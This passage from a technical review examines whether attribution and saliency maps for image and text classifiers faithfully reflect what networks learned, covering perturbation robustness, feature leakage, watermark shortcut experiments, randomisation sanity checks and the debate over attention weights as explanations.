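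Other researchers fault the method. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) summarises the position of David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola, who hold that an attribution method should be robust to local perturbations of the input. The practical argument is that nobody acts on infinitesimal changes. People want to know what would happen if the tumour were absent or the watermark were covered, and for that a map has to remain valid some distance from the exact image.

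The maximum function shows how much depends on the method. Each row of this table describes the same function at the same two inputs:

| Map | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Shapley values, missing inputs set to zero | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |
| Fall in output when one input becomes zero | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) |

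The first two maps flip, while the Shapley values barely change because they average over both orders of adding the inputs, and whichever input comes first supplies nearly all of the output. The last row shows that neither input matters much on its own, because the other can replace it. The gradient of (1, 0) is correct for changes smaller than 0.01. But if the first input fell by 0.5, the output would fall by 0.01, not the 0.5 that the gradient implies.

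It is also odd to call a maximum function fragile, because its output never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, and only its gradient jumps. A network can therefore have unstable gradient maps without any defect in its predictions. Calling such a network "fragile" doesn't mean the same thing as calling a network fragile because a perturbation changes its label.

However, a map can also stay the same when the network's computation has changed. When a different input becomes the larger one, the pooling unit passes on that input instead, and an engineer tracing signals through the network would want to know which one it passed on. Ju and colleagues' central argument is that a changed map may correctly reflect a change in how the model reached its answer, and that an unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same. In a two-class task, even random reasoning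 would give the same label half the time.

They tested this without relying on any attribution method. Their model first selected about a fifth of the words in a sentence from a film review, then classified the sentence as positive or negative from those words alone, so the selected words show what information the classifier used. The researchers searched for word substitutions that kept the meaning and the predicted label but changed the selection as much as possible. When they changed 10% of the words, the new selection shared no words with the original for 31.8% of the sentences, even though synonyms counted as the same word. When they changed 20%, the figure was 50.5%.

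So a model can reach the same label from entirely different evidence. The experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the variants were the worst a search could find. A fifth of a ten-word sentence is also only two words, so a complete change is easier than it sounds. The experiment fixed only the label, so it does not explain away the results of Dombrowski and colleagues, who held the whole output nearly constant.

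In a later study, *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to measure separately how much of the change in a map comes from the method. They object that the usual tests compare images that look alike to people but that the network may treat differently. In one of their examples, uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel led to a wrong label about half the time. They propose comparing maps only between nearby images with similar logits for the predicted class, and they train a generative network to produce such images.

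To test the idea, Kiourti and colleagues trained an accurate and an inaccurate network on each of three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays). An older measure of sensitivity ranked the methods differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10, for example, integrated gradients came last for the accurate network and fourth for the inaccurate one. The new measure gave the same ranking for both networks on every dataset. They take this as a sign that it measures the sensitivity of the method rather than the quality of the network.

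A constant ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure is the distance between raw scores, and a method that produces larger numbers will tend to rank as less robust on any network. Controlling for the output is a sound idea, but these experiments do it only loosely. The researchers allowed the logit to differ by as much as 5, which would change the odds of the class by a factor of about 150 if the other logits stayed the same, and a single logit does not determine the probabilities.

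### Measurements on newer networks

SqueezeNet and VGG-16 belong to the 2010s. Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a photograph into patches and compute, layer by layer, how much each patch should draw on the others. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured 13 methods on eight networks, most of them transformers or hybrids, with the same 1,000 photographs. One of their measures, Max-Sensitivity, records the largest change in a map over several slightly altered copies of an image, in this case three random ones. Lower values mean steadier maps:

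| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Swin-B (transformer with local windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 |
| Gradient times input | 0.91 | 3.29 | 1.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 |

The gradient map was more than three times as unstable on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50. On two of the hybrid and efficient designs it was about as steady as on ResNet-50, so this instability is not common to all transformers. Integrated gradients was much steadier than the gradient map on ViT-B/16 but slightly less steady on ResNet-50, so its advantage in the 2017 experiment does not hold for every network, at least for random changes.

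Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher derivatives, is the clearest case of a faulty method, though the fault shows only in a particular kind of network. On ViT-B/16, it was about nine times as unstable as Grad-CAM on the same photographs. Nishankar and colleagues trace this instability to a formula that divides by a quantity that can pass through zero when every patch influences every other. On Swin-B, where patches interact only within local windows, the two methods were almost equally stable.

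The averages come from a single random seed, and a few extreme images can dominate them. When the researchers repeated the Grad-CAM++ test on 100 images, the median was 2.0, the mean 18.1 and the worst value 523. Max-Sensitivity also doesn't account for changes in the network's output. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers, was the steadiest method on ViT-B/16, with a score of 0.09. But its maps were nearly flat and located the object poorly, so this stability has little value.

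Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, sought guarantees for individual pixels rather than averages. In each of 100 noisy copies of a photograph, they labelled a chosen percentage of the highest-scoring pixels important and the rest unimportant. They certified a pixel if it got the same label in clearly more than 75% of the copies. A theorem guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that no perturbation up to a certain length can change a certified pixel's label in the map that combines the copies' labels. They applied the procedure to 12 methods and five ImageNet networks, including ViT-B/16.

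Almost no pixels were certified in gradient maps, Guided Backpropagation maps or integrated gradients maps computed at the input level. LRP did much better, and so did RISE, which averages the network's responses to many randomly masked copies of the image. The gradient-based methods did badly on all five networks, so the weakness is not confined to older designs.

A missing certificate shows that a pixel's rank is unstable under noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, which is about 38 intensity levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. It does not prove that a tiny perturbation would change that rank. A certificate covers only perturbations with a total length of up to 0.10. The 8-level changes of Ghorbani and colleagues have a length of about 12 on that scale, so a certified LRP map and the manipulated LRP maps of Dombrowski and colleagues do not contradict each other. A certificate also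 does not make a map correct. Gradient maps at the network's last layer received many certificates because they showed an almost constant grid, whatever the photograph contained.

For chosen perturbations, the newer results agree with the old ones. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) compared chosen perturbations with Gaussian noise of matching strength on ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16. The chosen perturbations altered gradient maps, integrated gradients and a DeepLIFT-based version of SHAP significantly more than the noise did, and the effect was larger on the transformer. The network's confidence mostly changed by less than 5% on average. Some of the stronger settings left visible traces in the photograph, so not all of these perturbations are tiny.

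In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Their maps score each patch by its similarity to a phrase, without using gradients, so the curvature theorem does not cover them. On ImageNet, deliberately chosen perturbations reduced the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after to between 0.45 and 0.55, while no probability changed by more than 0.004. The overlap is the number of shared patches divided by the number in either set, so a value of 0.5 means that about two thirds of the top patches stayed the same. The effect was weaker on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, where the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87.

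In the same experiment, Babadi and Karimipour measured how much the perturbation changed the vector that CLIP uses to summarise each image. For two of the three models on ImageNet, the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed vectors was about 0.81, an angle of about 36 degrees. The probabilities stayed almost the same but the vectors did not, so part of the change in the maps may reflect a real change inside the model. For the third model, the similarity was 0.95, and the maps still changed substantially.

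### What would settle the question

Most of these experiments compare one map with another, and that comparison alone cannot show whether the method or the network is at fault. A more informative experiment would take pairs of images with nearly identical outputs and measure how much the network's internal activations differ between the two images. It would also measure how the output for each image responds to changes of a realistic size, such as covering the dog or removing the watermark. Whatever replaces the dog or the watermark would have to look natural, because unfamiliar images distort pixel-removal tests.

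If the map changed while the activations and responses stayed the same, the method would be at fault. If covering the dog mattered for one image but not the other, the network would have changed what it relies on, and a map that stayed the same would be wrong. Ju and colleagues suggest running such tests on networks trained to resist perturbations and excluding low-confidence predictions, because both steps make it less likely that the network's reasoning has shifted.

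Researchers could also measure the network's share of the blame directly, by training several networks to the same accuracy but with different curvature and applying one method to all of them. If the method became stable as the curvature fell, that would confirm the geometric explanation, but it would not show that the method suits the sharply curved networks people already use. There is already some indirect support for blaming the network. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) report that robust networks tend to have gradients that people find easier to interpret.

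In a third possible outcome, the activations change but the responses to realistic changes do not. This happens with the maximum function when the smaller of its two inputs becomes the larger. The gradient then correctly identifies which input passed through the unit but gives a wrong estimate of how much the output would fall without it. Whether the method has failed depends on which of the two the reader wanted to know.

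## Do maps follow what the network learned or what stands out in the image?

A researcher who adds a distractor to a set of images knows where it is and whether it carries information about the class. The researcher can then separate two explanations for a bright region in a map. The network may have learned to use that part of the image, or that part may have sharp edges or high pixel values that a map would highlight for any network.

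### A digit and an uninformative block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a line drawing of a square with two diagonals, which carries no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

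After training on these images, a fully connected network and ResNet-18, a convolutional network, both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blacking out the line drawing changed almost none of their predictions, yet their gradient maps highlighted both blocks. The gradient maps of adversarially trained networks, which had learned from images perturbed to cause mistakes, highlighted only the digit.

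An edge detector would also highlight both blocks, so the result for the ordinary networks might mean only that maps follow whatever stands out. Shah and colleagues proposed a different explanation, feature leakage. Because the digit appears at the top of some images and at the bottom of others, the network has to respond to digits in both places. The gradient for one image then marks every place where other images contain class information, even if this image has none there.

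They tested the idea with BlockMNIST-Top, a version in which the digit is always at the top. The line drawing stood out as much as before, but the gradient maps of ordinary networks now marked only the digit. Integrated gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion (which covers one patch at a time and records the change in output) also marked the drawing in the original version but not in BlockMNIST-Top. Standing out was therefore not enough to make the drawing appear in a map.

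A model with two inputs shows how leakage arises. Suppose each block is a single number. The block containing the digit is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other is 0. The function $f = x_1 + x_2$ classifies every image correctly, but its gradient is always (1, 1), even though only one block contains the digit. If the digit is always in the top block, $f = x_1$ is enough, and its gradient is (1, 0).

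Shah and colleagues proved a more general version for networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. Their input has $d$ blocks, all with a little random noise. One of the first $d/2$ blocks, chosen at random for each example, also contains the signal, and the last $d/2$ never do. The theorem concerns max-margin classifiers, which make the smallest score in favour of the correct class as large as possible. Earlier mathematical work had shown that training such a network leads to a max-margin classifier, if it converges. At least one of these classifiers has a loss gradient that satisfies, for every example,

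$$\left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j}\right\| = \begin{cases} c > 0 & \text{for } j \le d/2 \\ 0 & \text{for } j > d/2 \end{cases}$$

where $x_j$ is block $j$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The gradient ignores blocks that contain only noise in every example, but it cannot show which of the other blocks contains the signal in this one. The theorem does not rule out other max-margin classifiers with different gradients. However, when Shah and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons on ten inputs, five of which could contain the signal, the gradient was equally large on all five.

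The function $x_1 + x_2$ would respond to ink in the empty block, so (1, 1) correctly describes what it computes. Shah and colleagues accept that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but they worry that someone who sees the line drawing highlighted will conclude that the drawing influenced the prediction.

### Retraining on the highest and lowest scores

Nobody knows in advance which pixels of an ordinary photograph carry class information, so for real datasets Shah and colleagues adapted ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. They kept only the $k$% of pixels with the highest gradient scores in each image, blacked out the rest, and trained a new network on the result. They did the same with the $k$% of pixels that had the lowest scores, and subtracted one test accuracy from the other:

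$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A random ranking of the pixels gives zero on average. A negative value means a new network learned more from the pixels the map ranked lowest.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | Positive | Positive and larger |
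| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | Near zero for most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% | Positive |

The negative values are surprising, because even feature leakage should leave the brightest pixels somewhat informative. But the test assumes that the retrained network learns the same features as the original, which Shah and colleagues name as its main limitation. The BlockMNIST results are stronger evidence because they don't need that assumption.

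### Cats, dogs and a watermark

The study behind *Feature salience* applied the same idea to photographs. The researchers took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and added a pale, translucent logo with lettering near the top centre of some of them. The watermark covered about 12% of the pixels. They made three training sets from the same photographs:

- In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
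- In the balanced set, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- In the third set, no photograph had it.

They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each set, using different random splits of the photographs and different starting weights, and tested every network under all three conditions. The scores below give the percentage of cases in which a network rated a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph, so guessing would score 50:

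| Training set | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks had clearly relied on the watermark, since their score fell by 13 points when it was no longer linked to dogs. Using the watermark alone would give a score of 80 on the confounded images and 50 on the balanced ones. The balanced networks did almost equally well on all three sets of test images, so they had learned either to ignore the watermark or to subtract it.

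A map that follows what the network learned should therefore differ between the confounded and the balanced networks. To compare them, the researchers gave each network every test photograph twice, once with the watermark and once without. They used five methods: DeConvNet, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients) and two versions of LRP. LRP-ε is the basic rule with a small constant that prevents division by zero, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. For each map they computed the relative importance of the watermarked area,

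$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average } |\text{score}| \text{ of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average } |\text{score}| \text{ of all pixels}},$$

which is 1 if the area is as important as the average pixel. These are the averages for the dog photographs:

| Method | Confounded network | Balanced network | Network trained without watermarks | Confounded network, no watermark in the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
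| DeConvNet | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 1.11 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 1.15 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 1.00 |

The watermark's area received roughly twice the average importance when the watermark was present, whatever the network had learned about it, and about the average when it was absent. Across all three kinds of network, the watermark's presence explained between 45% (DeConvNet) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation in RIW. Whether a network had learned from confounded or balanced photographs explained only 2% to 3%.

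The last column contains another mismatch. In the confounded photographs, a missing watermark indicates a cat as strongly as a watermark indicates a dog. The watermark always had the same position, so that area was also informative when it was bare, but the maps did not mark it as especially important.

The researchers conclude that the maps mostly reflect salience, meaning visually prominent features of the test image such as bright pixels and sharp edges, but they don't rule out other influences. All five methods gave the highest scores for the networks that had never seen a watermark, so novelty also plays a part. The difference in training between these networks and the balanced ones explained 10% to 33% of the variation.

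The figure of 2% to 3% also understates the effect of learning, because it pools photographs with and without the watermark. The watermark's presence causes most of the variation in that pool, so any other factor can account for only a small share. Among watermarked dog photographs alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that training on confounded instead of balanced images accounts for roughly 10% to 30% of the variation, depending on the method.

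Even so, nobody could detect the shortcut from a single map. For integrated gradients, the averages of 1.80 and 1.64 are only 0.16 apart, while individual photographs typically differ from their average by about 0.2. A user also has no balanced network for comparison.

### Edges, brightness and inverted colours

As a control, the researchers computed maps without a network, using the Laplace filter, a standard edge detector. It adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself, so the result is zero in a uniform area and large at an edge. This filter gave the watermarked area of the dog photographs an RIW of 1.58, close to the 1.62 to 1.65 that four of the five methods gave for the balanced networks. The photographs' own pixel values, treated as a map, gave 1.39.

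The watermark adds both edges and brightness. To separate the two, the researchers inverted the colour code, making black 1 and white 0, and trained new networks. The photographs showed the same scenes, and the edge detector gave the same result. The new confounded networks relied on the watermark as heavily as the old ones, scoring 92.2 on confounded test images and about 78 on balanced ones.

But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area in all three kinds of network instead of raising it. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. DeConvNet and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present, which suggests they respond more to edges than to pixel values.

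All three methods whose results reversed measured importance relative to zero. As in the MNIST recoding experiment, zero now stood for white instead of black, so a pale watermark was close to zero and scored low, however much the network relied on it. Someone searching for shortcuts would therefore see the same fault in the network clearly under one colour code and only faintly under another.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed the brightness of whole photographs. They encoded 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles as hue, lightness and saturation channels. For the confounded training set, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. For the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. The confounded networks relied on the shortcut more than before, scoring 96.8 on confounded test images and 64.3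 on balanced ones.

Darkness was as informative as brightness in the confounded set, so a map that reflected what the network had learned should have given the lightness channel more importance for both dark and light photographs. Instead, for every kind of network, four of the five methods gave the channel more importance in lightened photographs and less in darkened ones. DeConvNet came closer to the expected pattern, giving the channel slightly more importance for both dark and light photographs in the confounded networks and showing no noticeable difference in the others.

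### The horse photographs again

The watermark experiment was designed to test a well-known success story. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues studied classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 classes. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's copyright tag near the bottom, which nobody had noticed for years. An LRP map for one classifier mainly highlighted the tag instead of the horse. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in extreme cases explanations can reveal such a fault from a single test image.

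The cat and dog photographs make that claim hard to accept. If watermarks also light up in the maps of networks that gain nothing from them, a bright tag in one map is weak evidence of a shortcut. The map led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the tag, but they got better evidence by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. These edits show that the classifier relied on the tag, whether or not the map was right.

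The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector classifier rather than a deep network. This older design summarises local patterns in a photograph and passes the summary to a linear model. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a deep network that was about as accurate on horses. Its map marked the horse and rider, and removing the tag changed neither its prediction nor its map. If salience alone determined the maps, they should have highlighted the tag for both classifiers. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the researchers used different LRP rules for the two. For the deep network, they used LRP-αβ with the settings that the watermark study later used.

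Some of their other findings are harder to explain by salience, because the models relied on areas that are not the most eye-catching part of a picture. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water, and its maps marked the water while giving negative scores to boats that hid it. Through an automated search of many maps, they also found that the deep network used the padding added to make aeroplane photographs square. This padding was mostly plain blue, and changing how it was filled strongly affected the network's output.

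The clearest counterexample comes from the video game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break through a wall of bricks. Lapuschkin and colleagues saved a network at 200 stages of training and computed LRP maps for the same 1,000 game frames at every stage. They repeated the training six times. Importance rose first on the ball, then on the paddle, and later on the gaps at the sides of the wall, as the network learned to tunnel through. Because the frames stayed the same, their edges and brightness cannot explain why the maps changed.

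*Feature salience* suggests that such games may make the maps look better than they are, because the important objects contrast sharply with a plain background. That could explain why the ball is bright, but not why importance moved elsewhere during training. The evidence therefore suggests that salience can hide the effect of learning when only one map is available, but it does not support the broad claim that maps are unaffected by what a network has learned.

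### Networks with random weights

An earlier study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), addressed the same question by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. A map that depends on the learned weights should change as they are replaced. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but the Guided Backpropagation maps hardly did, even though the networks could no longer classify anything.

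Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, a bird's outline was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When they kept the plus and minus signs, however, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the last layers. The learned information was in the signs, which many published maps discard.

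They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Their integrated gradients maps still showed recognisable digits, and the paper warns that an analyst could mistake the maps for legitimate explanations.

Part of the reason is simple multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied one photograph by two unrelated arrays of random numbers, and the results still resembled each other because they shared the photograph. Edges have a further cause, which a network with a single three-by-three filter $w$ makes visible. If its output is the sum of all its ReLU neurons, the gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

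$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. In a uniform part of the image, neighbouring neurons are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge, the pattern of active neurons changes and so does the gradient. Even an untrained convolutional network can therefore produce a map that outlines objects.

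Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a programming error in the 2018 code that had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical while the early layers changed. The method still failed after the error was corrected, because its maps stayed the same when the last layer was randomised. Several other methods also failed, including DeConvNet, PatternAttribution and most versions of LRP. DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule passed.

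Sixt and colleagues proved why one version of LRP, which passes back only positive contributions, produces maps that hardly depend on the class they are supposed to explain. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices gives almost the same direction whatever the starting point. Suppose that each of two neurons passes two thirds of its relevance straight back and one third across to the other's side. Relevance that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.67, 0.33), then (0.56, 0.44), then (0.52, 0.48), and relevance that starts as (0, 1) approaches the same even split. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, this rule produced almost identical maps for both animals.

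In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, defended the methods that fail the checks. One objection concerns the scoring. The checks commonly use the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures patch by patch, and count a low similarity as a pass. They proved that, among maps with given patch averages and no negative correlation between patches, a map uncorrelated with the original has the lowest expected similarity. Pure noise therefore passes easily, and noisy gradient maps have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

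They also argue that a correct map should partly survive when the later layers are randomised. Suppose the network computes $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the early layers, which keep their learned weights, and $g$ is the later layers, which become random. If $\phi$ does not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no choice of $g$ can make the network respond to it, and the lake should stay dark in every map. They saw this in VGG-16 when they randomised everything after the twelfth layer. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers carry information past the random weights. Randomising a single layer sometimes left the logits strongly correlated with the originals, so a correct map should not have changed much either.

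These objections weaken the randomisation checks as a way of ranking methods, but they do not explain how a map that is almost the same for every class can be informative about any one of them. They also apply less to the watermark study, which did not use the similarity index and compared only networks that worked well. The work of Sixt and colleagues does apply to that study, because LRP-αβ and DeConvNet are among the methods that largely ignore later layers. But integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε do not have this fault, and their maps followed the watermark just as closely.

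### Could a correct map highlight the watermark anyway?

The watermark study measured absolute scores, and the experiments with random weights showed how much information that can remove. The heartbeat example makes the problem concrete. Let the signal $s = 1$ stand for the animal and the heartbeat $d = 3$ for the watermark, so that the input is (4, 3) with the watermark and (1, 0) without it. A balanced network subtracts the watermark completely and computes $x_1 - x_2$. A confounded network keeps part of it as evidence and computes, for example, $x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$. Gradient times input then gives:

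| Network | Scores without watermark | Scores with watermark | Sum of absolute scores with watermark | Change in output due to watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (1, 0) | (4, −3) | 7 | 0 |
| Confounded | (1, 0) | (4, −1.5) | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Adding the watermark raises the sum of absolute scores from 1 to 7 in the balanced network and to 5.5 in the other, so the watermark's presence affects the sum far more than the training does. The balanced network has the higher sum although the watermark does not affect its output. Yet each score correctly reflects the network's arithmetic. Adding up the signed scores separates the two networks, because that total rises by 0 in the balanced network and by 1.5 in the other. We should therefore expect high absolute scores for a watermark when a network uses those pixels to cancel it.

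The researchers considered this kind of suppression and rejected it as the main cause, because networks trained without watermarks gave the highest scores. But those networks had never been trained to ignore watermarks, and their accuracy suggests that watermarks affected their predictions, so a map of what they computed should mark the watermark. Their accuracy fell from 89.8 on clean photographs to 87.1 on balanced ones and 84.7 on confounded ones. Most of the watermarks in the confounded images were on dogs, so the larger drop there suggests that a watermark tended to make the networks more likely to classify a photograph as a cat, although the results varied considerably between networks.

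This defence explains the main result better than the experiment with inverted colours, in which networks that relied equally on the watermark produced opposite changes in the maps. It also does not help a user who wants to tell from the absolute scores whether the watermark is a shortcut.

The study has other limits. All the watermark networks had the same small design, with three convolutional layers, so the result may not carry over to large networks or vision transformers. The researchers used each method's default settings. Tuning might improve the maps, but the kind of tuning they discuss requires someone to mark the correct regions beforehand, which is impossible when looking for an unknown shortcut. They also measured only the watermarked area, and acknowledge that the cat or dog may have received equal or higher scores in some photographs.

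### An experiment that would decide

The results from BlockMNIST-Top and the watermark study seem to conflict, because the maps stayed dark over a conspicuous drawing in the first but lit up over a conspicuous watermark in the second. The drawing may have stayed dark because no useful information ever appeared in that part of the image, so the network could ignore that area entirely. The watermark covered part of the photograph where an ear or the background might help to identify the animal, so the network may have had to process those pixels.

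To test this, researchers could add a blank strip to every photograph and put the watermark there. A balanced network would have no image under the watermark to subtract it from, and no reason to look at the strip. The researchers could then independently vary how strongly the watermark is associated with dogs and how much it stands out. *Feature salience* suggests varying salience step by step. For each network, the researchers would measure how much removing the watermark changes the difference between the dog and cat logits. As long as the training set includes photographs with and without the watermark, both versions would be familiar to the network.

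If the signed scores in the strip followed this change however bold the watermark was, the maps would be following what the network had learned. If the maps highlighted a bold watermark whose removal changed nothing, but missed a faint one that decided the answer, they would be following what stands out in the image. Repeating the test with inverted colours would show which methods depend on how colours are coded.

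Integrated gradients would automatically pass a version of this test that uses the clean photograph as the baseline. Only the watermark's pixels could then receive a nonzero score, and the scores would have to add up to the change the watermark causes in the output. But anyone with the clean photograph can measure that change directly, without a map.

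## Does the problem extend to attention weights and circuit explanations?

A gradient map or a Shapley value takes a separate calculation after the prediction. A transformer, the design behind most current language models and many image classifiers, produces map-like numbers while making the prediction. It represents each word or image patch as a vector, called a token, and its attention layers average these vectors:

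$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector of token $t$. The softmax function computes the attention weights $\alpha_t$ from scores that measure how well each token matches a query vector. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they can look like each token's share of responsibility for the output.

But a large weight does not guarantee a large influence. If the next layer multiplies the average by a weight vector $\theta$, token $t$ contributes $\alpha_t\,\theta^\top h_t$, which is zero whenever $h_t$ is perpendicular to $\theta$. Very different weights can also give the same average. If three words have the one-number vectors 2, 1 and 0, the weights (0, 1, 0) and (½, 0, ½) both give 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the result, so that only one set of weights remains. Even then, each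 $h_t$ may contain information about other words, because earlier layers have mixed their vectors.

### Two papers on text classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested how much this matters in practice. Their main model was a recurrent network rather than a transformer. It reads a text forwards and backwards and produces one vector per word, and a single attention layer then averages the vectors. They trained it on film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, as well as on question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

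They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word was left out. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the words in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47 for the gradient and between 0.05 and 0.44 for leaving words out. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that much of the mismatch arises because a recurrent network's vector for one word also contains information about its neighbours.

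Next, they kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and gave essentially the same prediction. In many texts, the new weights had almost no overlap with the old ones. The main exception was the discharge summaries of patients whom the model had identified as diabetic, probably because the answer depended on a few telling words.

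Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search was too unconstrained because it set new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. A model that reduces a 179-word review to a single probability can reach the same number in many ways. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

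They first checked whether the models needed attention at all. Giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. They dropped these two tasks because, if a model works equally well without learned weights, it is unsurprising that other weights give the same prediction. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

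They then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. They measured the difference in weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. On four tasks, the new networks reached average divergences of 0.41 to 0.51, while the predicted probabilities changed by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average and the F1 scores matched the originals. So the weights can differ while the predictions stay nearly the same, even when a single network has to produce the weights for all texts. But the effect was smaller than in the search by Jain and Wallace, and for patients without diabetes, just training with a new random seed changed the weights considerably.

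Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether the weights contain useful information. They trained a simple network that sees each word without its context, and forced it to average the words with weights supplied from outside. The table gives its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
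| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better guides than the substitutes on three of the four tasks. This is good evidence that attention picks out words related to the label, which is what matters to someone who wants a map of the signal. It is weaker evidence about what the recurrent network computed, because the scores come from a different network. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves conclude that, given their results, anyone looking for the one faithful explanation in attention weights should be cautious.

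### High attention on empty background

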